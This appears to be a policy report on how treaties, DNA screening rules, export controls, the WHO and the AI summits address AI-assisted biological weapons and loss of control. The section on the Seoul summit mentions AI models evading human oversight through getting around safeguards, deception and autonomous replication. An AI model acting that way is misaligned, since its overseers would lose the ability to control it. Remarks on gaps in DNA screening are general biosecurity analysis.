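**Annual meetings.** The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) recalls a decision to hold a three-day meeting every year from 2023 to 2026. The meetings have done little beyond setting dates. Russia objects to how observers would take part, so members cannot adopt rules of procedure, and without rules they cannot discuss substance. The 2025 meeting lasted one day. Delegations disagree about whether the annual meeting should supervise the new mechanisms. It could act every year, whereas the Review Conference acts every five years, but only if Russia stopped blocking it.

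**Sanctions and export controls.** The draft refers to "unilateral coercive measures", which mainly means economic and trade sanctions. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to keep the final decision. CBW Events considers this probably the hardest issue, with positions that go back decades. India and Norway led the talks on it. By 21 August, delegates had agreed on all but one sub-paragraph of a paragraph on transfers by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said.

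The cooperation mechanism would have a trust fund. India pointed out that the plan had already been scaled back from compulsory contributions to voluntary ones. The United States then opposed wording that would let donors other than member states contribute, although every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors. The US position would exclude the European Union, which is not a member, and the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. Canada and South Africa led talks on the fund and reported no agreement.

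Smaller arguments continued over the China-backed Tianjin guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct, and over how to choose experts. On 18 August the United States alone refused to join a consensus on fair geographical representation and gender balance among the experts.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation, including on the convention. The record of that week suggests that the United States was also an obstacle, at least on money and the choice of experts.

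### How the scientific mechanism could take up AI

The planned mechanism has two levels. A Review Group, open to all member states, would meet in Geneva for four days a year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do most of the technical work. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), presents the scientific board of the chemical weapons body as one possible model. That board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity.

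CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes the method for choosing the committee's experts that was gaining support in February. Governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would draw up a list, and the Review Conference would adopt it as a package. Compulsory contributions from member states would pay for the experts, who would act as individuals and declare conflicts of interest. Delegates did not settle what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict.

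The Review Conference, which sets the themes, could put AI on the agenda, or member states could approve it later as an extra topic. The mechanism could then set up a temporary working group at 60 days' notice, or sooner if its members agreed. Delegates added the exception because some problems need attention in less than two months. The Reporting Committee would assess the evidence, and the Review Group would report to governments that year. Experts simulated a similar process in Trieste in 2024.

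Suppose a developer published a model in early 2028 that could design viruses able to infect people. A temporary group could meet by spring and advise governments by the end of the year. That is slow compared with how often AI companies release models, but under the present system the members might not consider the matter together until the 2032 Review Conference.

The mechanism could only advise. It could not make a company hand over a model for testing, and governments could ignore its findings. The value of its advice would also depend on what governments asked. If they asked whether AI creates risks for the convention, the experts could truthfully say yes, but that answer would help nobody. It would be more useful to ask which safeguards still work once a model's weights are public, though that question would be more likely to annoy a government whose companies publish weights. Speakers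 at UNIDIR's event in August suggested that experts who disagree should record their dissent openly in the report, which would at least stop the most cautious member from setting the wording.

### Could AI verify compliance?

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed Trump's attention to the subject and called the use of advanced technology a promising step.

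Few details followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the United States published no plan with the speech and submitted no working paper to the Working Group's December 2025 session. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva and suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his own speech but did not link it to AI. The speakers avoided an audience member's questions about how anyone would make sure that such a system worked.

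Shortly before the event, Fluegel argued that the technical details mattered less than the political opening, and that diplomats should use that opening to win American support for other parts of the convention. The August session only modestly supports this argument. The American delegation pressed for annual scientific reports, which would strengthen the convention, but it also raised concerns about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

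AI could probably help with narrower tasks. Fluegel mentions scanning public information for hints of a secret programme. UNIDIR describes early research at two universities in Hamburg in which an AI model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If the readings change, someone may have swapped the strain for one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers hope to detect such swaps without exposing the company's trade secrets. But the method needs sensors inside the plant, so it could work only where the owner or the government lets inspectors in.

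Remote detection is even harder because weapons programmes are rare. A system might monitor 10,000 laboratories and factories, five of which do weapons work. If it detects 90% of the weapons sites and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, it will flag four or five real cases and about 200 false ones. Someone would then have to visit all of them, and the convention has no inspectors. Real performance might be worse, because developers have very few confirmed weapons programmes to train a model on.

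An AI system also cannot observe intent, and the general-purpose criterion depends on intent. Lewis notes that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. Lewis also cites the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which was based on satellite images and soil samples. The United States suspected the factory of involvement with chemical weapons, not biological ones, but the case still shows how badly a government can err when it relies on evidence gathered from outside. Trust would also be a problem, because Iran is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model that it cannot examine. A state that could examine the model might learn how to evade it.

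### The December deadline and the Geneva Protocol

The Working Group's tenth and final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres opened it by warning of a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers". The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. The Eleventh is due in 2032.

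NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether negotiators made enough progress in August to finish on time. Negotiators often make their last concessions just before a deadline, so the open disputes don't prove that the session will fail. Even if it succeeds, the results could be delayed. Meyer has warned that they might have to wait until 2032 if the 2027 conference merely starts a process. Another problem is that the mechanism's chair is supposed to draw up the list of experts before the Review Conference, but only that conference can create the mechanism. CBW Events suggests a one-off arrangement for the start.

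Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He expected members to lose years of work and return to where they stood in 2021. He wanted to hurry the delegates, so the warning may be somewhat exaggerated. The ban would remain in force, and a later conference could reuse the green text. But after the failure of 2001, members took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda, and CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks.

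Some individual delegates have begun to discuss using a different forum. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so its members could plausibly take up investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice that investigators need. Because the protocol has no equivalent of Article X, nobody would have to balance a scientific mechanism against a cooperation mechanism.

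That would remove one obstacle, but also a main reason for developing countries to take part. The protocol has no secretariat or regular conferences either, so governments would have to create them. Most importantly, it does not ban developing or stockpiling weapons. AI is most likely to help a weapons programme during design and production, which the protocol does not cover. The protocol would be a reasonable place to improve the response to an attack, but a poor substitute for the Working Group's plans on AI. Lewis is sceptical of any large forum and argues that each additional participant makes it harder to agree on AI limits. That objection is stronger against binding limits on AI than against an advisory committee.

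The UN Secretary-General can already investigate an alleged attack without any reform of either treaty. The General Assembly asked for such investigations in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed them in 1988. Any UN member state can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General then decides whether to send a team, drawing on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The team takes samples, interviews witnesses and examines patients, and its report goes to the member states. The team needs the host government's permission to enter, and it can investigate only the use of weapons, not their development in a secret laboratory.

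The missions since 1987, in Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, all concerned chemical weapons, and no team has yet investigated a biological attack under this arrangement. An AI-designed agent would be a difficult first case. If its genome had no close natural relative, investigators might quickly recognize that the outbreak was deliberate, but they would have fewer known strains to help them trace its source. Governments could prepare now by nominating specialists in genome design and paying for laboratory exercises, neither of which would require a consensus in Geneva.

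## Which other bodies govern AI biology tools, DNA orders and laboratories?

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves practical controls to national governments, and no single body coordinates those controls. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon with AI's help would need a capable model, then synthetic DNA or material from another source, equipment, and a place to work. Rules can apply at each of these points, and health authorities can still limit the damage after an attack. The table lists who sets international rules at each point. None of these bodies has rules on loss of control.

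| Point of control | Main international body | Legal force | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models and biological data | None with legal powers; the AIxBio Global Forum and the INHR/CNAS dialogue give advice | None | Experts agree on texts among themselves |
| DNA orders | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Voluntary, unless a law or contract demands the standard | National standards bodies vote |
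| Equipment and exports | Australia Group | None of its own; members apply its lists through national law | Consensus |
| Laboratories | World Health Organization (WHO) | Guidance only | WHO issues guidance; its members usually adopt resolutions by consensus |
| Detection and response | WHO | The health regulations bind almost every country; the pandemic agreement is not in force | A majority can pass regulations and two-thirds can pass a treaty, but members usually seek consensus |
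| All of the above | UN Security Council, through Resolution 1540 | Binding on every UN member | The Council votes, with five vetoes; its 1540 Committee works by consensus |

### A legal duty on every state

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, including the few that have not joined the Biological Weapons Convention. States must not support non-state actors that seek these weapons. They must also outlaw such activity and keep "appropriate effective" controls on related materials, including at their borders.

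The resolution does not mention AI, but its definition of related materials includes technology that is on a state's own control list and could be used to design a weapon. A government could therefore bring an AI model under the resolution by listing it. No state has to do so, and the Council never defined "appropriate effective", so a country with no rules on DNA orders could argue that it complies.

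The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's 15 members, collects national reports and connects states that need help to states that offer it. It does not investigate or punish violations. Its mandate runs until November 2032, and a comprehensive review is due in 2027. The review could encourage states to include DNA screening in their controls, which would not require a new treaty, but any Council member could block the wording.

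### Access to models and data

No intergovernmental body decides who may use a biological design tool or train one on sensitive data. EU law places some duties on developers of general-purpose models, but experts do most of the international work on biological tools.

NTI launched the AIxBio (AI combined with biology) Global Forum in 2024. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Tianjin University, and experts from India, Jordan and Nigeria. The Forum's recommendations are not binding. In 2025 more than 35 experts called on governments, companies, scientists and funders to guard against misuse. NTI's *A Call to Action* advertised an event at the biological weapons talks in Geneva about their statement.

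The Forum began with two working groups, one on safeguards for biological design tools and one on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. More than 50 experts attended their opening sessions, according to Teran, a consultant to NTI. The Forum's spring 2026 survey of the field found steady, incremental progress, including coding agents that make computational biology easier.

NTI and Concordia AI started another group in 2026 to make biological evaluations comparable. Evaluators in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States use different methods, and their findings on the same model can appear to conflict. For example, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* notes that a model's score can change if the tester sets its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and that testers do not always report the setting.

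The group also wants evaluators to be clearer about what each kind of study can prove. A capability evaluation measures how well a system performs set tasks. A low score is reassuring only if the test was sensitive enough and the testers elicited the system's full ability. A safeguard evaluation shows whether controls block harmful help, but not whether the underlying model lacks the knowledge. An uplift study, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, measures how much AI improves people's performance. None of these studies measures biological risk directly, because risk also depends on who is using the model and what other obstacles they face.

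The group plans a shared research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a standard reporting template. It will also run an exercise in which participants use the same finding to decide whether to release a model. The exercise may be the most useful of these because it could show whether organisations disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

The group admits members by invitation, keeps their names secret, and lets participants discuss only public information. It will not test models or certify results. These rules make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to take part without breaking the law or spreading dangerous details. They also prevent a government that doubts a company's unpublished tests from using the group to check them.

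A second set of proposals comes from a dialogue run by INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dialogue deals mainly with military AI and includes experts from the United States, China, Russia and ten other countries. Its working group on AI and biology first met in May 2024. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals and lists 15 endorsing organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no governments. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS is not listed because it never makes institutional endorsements.

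The proposals call for governments to "establish" screening policies for DNA orders and "require" regular safety evaluations of the most dangerous capabilities. They are weaker on open models, asking governments only to "consider whether and how to limit open access to model weights" where developers have trained a model on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The difference suggests that the experts found it easier to agree on DNA screening than on open models.

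Some of the other proposals would require few resources. Each government would name an official technical contact on AI and biology for other governments, and governments would share information about threats. This could help if, for example, a Chinese supplier refused a suspicious order and expected the buyer to try an American supplier next. The glossary extends "biosafety" to wrong or misaligned AI outputs that could cause serious accidental harm, which is the closest the text comes to discussing loss of control.

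### Should governments restrict biological AI tools?

The main argument for restricting these tools is that later checks may fail. A DNA supplier can block only the orders it recognises as dangerous, and AI can design sequences that work like a known threat but look different. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that major suppliers updated their methods after researchers demonstrated this, but that performance still varies between screening programs.

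Few people propose banning biological design tools. The usual proposals are to verify the users of the most capable ones and to keep data on the most dangerous pathogens out of training. Brian Hie's team designed working viruses without such data, so at least some useful research does not need it. The weakness of excluding this data is that someone who has it might use it to train a published model further.

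Critics object that the same tools help design vaccines and medicines, so every delay harms people's health. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's role in solutions as to its threats. Poorer countries have another reason to object, because a scientist at a small university in West Africa might fail an identity check designed around well-known American institutions, and a foreign company or government could cut off access at any time.

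Supporters of restrictions can reply that the rules need to cover only a few tools. INHR/CNAS limit their recommendations to harms that could have a global impact, and ask governments to weigh the benefits of open release as well as the risks. Developers can also let scientists use a model online without sharing the weights, and regional institutions could vouch for users unknown to a foreign company. Countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most in a pandemic, so they also have an interest in prevention. But the host still controls online access, and a promise of fair treatment gives poorer countries little protection if they have no say in who qualifies.

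The objections are convincing against requiring licences for every biological tool, but less convincing against withholding a small amount of data. Most drug research does not need a model trained on potential pandemic viruses, but some vaccine research does, and those scientists would need a quick way to get approval.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. The method restricts nobody, but a DNA supplier that found the mark could connect an order to the model that designed the protein. This would help only with tools whose developers adopt the mark, and a person planning an attack could choose a tool without it.

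### How DNA screening works

Suppliers of synthetic DNA turn sequences on a computer into physical material, so they have a chance to stop a dangerous design. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the international standard, British guidance, American policy and the industry's own protocol, which have converged on similar steps. The supplier verifies every customer's identity and checks each order against known "sequences of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent. Most orders raise no concern and go ahead. If an order contains such a sequence, the supplier also has to establish that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. It should refuse suspicious orders and, where appropriate, report them to the authorities.

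Zakaria and colleagues describe ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening. It covers gene fragments, genes and genomes, but ISO cannot make any country or company adopt it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, also has no legal powers, but it helps suppliers screen. It offers open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism, brings suppliers together to work on standards, and maps who screens.

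### Which countries require it?

The United States has the most detailed requirement, but it applies only to federally funded research. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will phase it in until October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The standards agency NIST will approve the screening software and run mock attacks to test suppliers. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

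Privately funded laboratories are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that they account for about 25% of American research on human pathogens. NIST's duties also depend on funding it may not receive. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but shares this concern about funding.

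Congress could require all DNA suppliers to screen orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from a Republican and a Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate DNA synthesis. A bipartisan House bill has similar aims, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in its next term. In June, scientists, former White House officials and the heads of major AI companies signed a letter supporting mandatory screening (reproduced in HEAL Security's *Open Letter*, 2026). AI companies have some self-interest here, because the duty would fall on DNA suppliers instead of them. But major DNA suppliers also support legislation, partly because they now compete with firms that don't screen.

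Elsewhere, governments have mostly proposed rules or issued advice. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list no country with a law in force that makes all its suppliers screen:

- **European Union.** The proposed Biotech Act would oblige every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reports progress on a companion law about genetically modified microorganisms, but the screening duties are in the main regulation. The act would also create an advisory group to monitor risks that include AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.
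- **New Zealand.** A government bill would make screening mandatory, but it has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms.
- **United Kingdom.** Guidance has been in place since October 2024, and following it is voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months.
- **China and India.** Neither has a national screening policy. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry's international consortium and attest that they screen.

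### What is lost when some suppliers do not screen

Gaps in one country weaken screening everywhere because refused buyers can go elsewhere. IBBIS found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. The true number may be higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened may also be higher than the share of suppliers, since 69 large suppliers could handle many more orders than hundreds of small ones. Even so, Zakaria and colleagues worry that companies that pay for screening could lose customers to companies that skip it and offer lower prices and faster delivery.

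Screening also fails at companies that do it. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so it may miss one that is dangerous only when combined with orders from other suppliers.

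Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to pass realistic tests. If that 90% refers only to suppliers that screen, about 28% of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. This helps explain why Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also aim to keep would-be attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. They acknowledge that advances in AI and DNA assembly may make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and are prepared to give it lower priority if that happens.

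Countries can close the gaps without all passing laws at once. American buyers make about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers will screen orders to keep these customers. They estimate that American rules could reduce risk in roughly half of global orders. That estimate seems optimistic under the November policy, which leaves out private buyers, but more plausible if Congress covers the whole market.

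Poorer countries may need help with screening more than pressure to adopt it. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries and found that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues found no organised opposition to screening in many such places, where governments had not considered it. They recommend starting with basic checks and free software, because requiring the most advanced methods from the start could deter small suppliers from taking part.

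### Equipment and exports

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985, maintains common lists of goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union; China and Russia are not members. Members put the lists into national law, and each decides whether to license an export. The lists cover pathogens, toxins, some genetic material and equipment such as large fermenters. They also cover machines that assemble long pieces of DNA and, since 2021, certain software for those machines.

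Export law already gives governments some control over DNA suppliers. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that companies in more than 50 countries need to screen orders to comply with it, and that in most places it is the main means of enforcing screening. But a company breaks these laws only when it sends controlled material abroad without a licence, so domestic sales can fall outside them.

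The Australia Group could in principle add biological AI models to its control lists, but its controls exempt software and technology in the public domain. A listing would therefore not stop people from downloading a model that a university had already published. It would be more useful for model weights that a company keeps private.

Benchtop synthesizers are a more immediate problem because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse a job unless approved screening software authorises it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back older ones but are not required to. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full time on making these machines secure.

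### Laboratories, outbreaks and the WHO

The WHO publishes the most widely used international guidance on laboratory safety and security. Its 2022 framework on responsible use of the life sciences covers research that others could misuse. INHR/CNAS took their definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from that framework. In 2024 WHO members passed a resolution urging governments to strengthen laboratory controls, but the guidance is still voluntary. WHO teams inspect the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the remaining authorised stocks of smallpox virus, but they have no general right to inspect other laboratories.

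The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and introduced its own policy on high-risk life sciences research in July. In Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, says the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including work abroad without proper oversight, and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. Because the United States funds so much biomedical research, the policy could affect some foreign laboratories more than the WHO's advice does.

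If prevention fails, the International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak might become an international emergency. It must also share information about an unusual event, whatever its origin. A government can ask for help without proving that an outbreak was deliberate or that anyone used AI, and the WHO cannot send a team into a country without its government's consent. Amendments in force since September 2025, which the United States rejected, added a higher level of alarm called the "pandemic emergency".

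WHO members adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025. It commits parties to better prevention, including in laboratories, and to fairer access to vaccines, but gives the WHO no power over national laws. Countries cannot sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and it takes effect only after 60 ratifications.

The annex also concerns genetic sequence data, which puts it in tension with proposals to limit the data AI developers can use. Health officials want laboratories everywhere to receive the sequence of a new virus within days, and many poorer countries will share sequences only in return for a fair supply of vaccines. Supporters of data limits would let those laboratories have the sequence but keep it out of the training data for open models. Someone would then have to decide which institutions count as outbreak laboratories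 and which as AI developers, and some are both.

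## What have the AI summits agreed on catastrophic risk?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. The declarations from Bletchley Park (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024) address both biological and loss-of-control risks, while those from Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) mention neither. None of the four declarations is legally binding.

The summit series has no charter, secretariat or voting rules. The host government chooses the theme, leads the drafting and invites others to sign the result. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, so no government has the kind of veto that slows the biological weapons talks. But a host that badly wants a particular government's signature has a reason to cut whatever that government objects to.

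### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain called the first summit on frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days earlier, lists the risks to be managed as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed to the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. Russia was not represented at the summit.

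*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The countries were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

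This wording is broad enough that "biotechnology" might refer to a weapon or a laboratory accident, and the declaration does not define "control". The countries resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act", but set no deadline and named no specific measure. The declaration mattered mainly because the United States and China accepted the same description of the problem.

Two other results of the summit have lasted. British ministers told Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. That report became the International AI Safety Report. Ministers also announced the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

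South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, and put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Even so, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most specific text that any summit has produced on the two risks. In it, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using "chemical or biological weapons". That sentence does not cover state weapons programmes, although the ministers also recalled the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540.

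On loss of control, the ministers at Seoul named a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" as a risk. Their examples were getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. The International AI Safety Report later gave three conditions for loss of control, and the Seoul wording covers two of them, a model's ability and its tendency to undermine control.

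The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described a stronger promise than the one in the statement, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The Paris summit adopted no thresholds, and governments still share none.

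Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement, which contains the summits' clearest wording on loss of control. China, one of the two countries where most leading developers are based, joined the discussions in person but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had both supported the Bletchley text, did not sign either. The Seoul summit also produced company commitments and an agreement to start a network of national safety institutes.

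### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to jobs, innovation, culture and AI in the public interest. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on the day. The signatories called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against market concentration. They praised the earlier summits' safety work and noted the companies' commitments. The risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", mainly the spread of false content.

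The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, so its refusal was not opposition to AI safety. The summit created an observatory for AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI, neither of which works on biological misuse or loss of control.

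India, the first developing country to host a summit, wanted to spread the benefits of AI more widely and organised the New Delhi meeting around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, energy efficiency and access to computing power. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

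The New Delhi Declaration's own list has 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United Kingdom, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead gives 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

Investors promised more than governments did, pledging over $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes voluntary pledges by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These concern data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, so they add nothing to what companies had promised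 in Seoul about severe risks. Specialists did discuss safety in New Delhi, but in panels and side events. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that speakers at one of these, run by AI Safety Connect, worried that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

### Did the series move away from safety?

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* sums up a common view that each summit host set its own emphasis: existential risk in Britain, security and innovation in South Korea, economic and social effects in France, and inclusive development in India. The summit texts mostly support this view.

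| Summit | Countries signing, besides the EU | United States | China | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Partly covered, through "biotechnology" | Named but not defined |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Named, for non-state actors | Described, with examples |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 in first reports | Refused | Signed | None | None |
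| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | Signed | Signed | None | None |

The wording on catastrophic risk became more precise between the first two summits and then abruptly disappeared. The summits also addressed development from the start. The Bletchley Declaration opens with the benefits of AI and mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals before it reaches catastrophic harm. Later hosts dropped the material on catastrophic harm and expanded the material on benefits and development.

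The hosts' preferences explain only some of this. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government would probably have resisted wording like Seoul's no matter who hosted.

Critics of the shift can point to the missing thresholds. Ministers had given themselves a deadline for setting them, but the next host had other priorities and the summits had no permanent staff to follow up. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that the emphasis on benefits in Paris also raised doubts about the future of the companies' commitments. Of the 28 countries that agreed to a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, 26 later signed a text in New Delhi that contained no such warning.

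The main reply is that the early summits were too narrow to last. The New Delhi summit included 61 countries that had not been represented at Bletchley Park. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop where more than 65 people from five regions discussed the next summit. The participants welcomed the wider attendance in India and wanted future meetings to prioritise present harms, such as biometric surveillance and data centres' water use, as well as frontier risks. Governments are more likely to keep attending if the agenda includes their own concerns.

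Countries that build no advanced models also have an interest in how others build them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, made this point on a New Delhi panel by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, but its airport depends on other countries making them safely.

Wider membership could help more with biological risk than with loss of control, because biological suppliers and laboratories are widely spread while loss of control depends on a few developers. The gain is only potential for both risks, since the new countries signed nothing about either. No government has formally withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, so diplomats can still quote it to any country that agreed to it.

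### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 companies on 21 May 2024. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the total had risen to 20 organisations by February 2025.

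Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The text, which a database of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes what a framework must contain:

- thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, with examples and an explanation of how the company chose them
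- tests of how close a model is to a threshold, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold
- a procedure for models that reach it

The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would be enough. This is the strongest promise from any of the summits, and the G7 code for developers has no equivalent.

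The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. The commitments also don't name biological weapons or loss of control, so each company decides which severe risks to cover. One developer might refuse to release a model that could help a beginner make a known pathogen, while another might refuse only if the model could help an expert design a new one. Both would meet the commitments, although the second would release much more dangerous models.

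Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. The text sets no penalty for companies that publish nothing.

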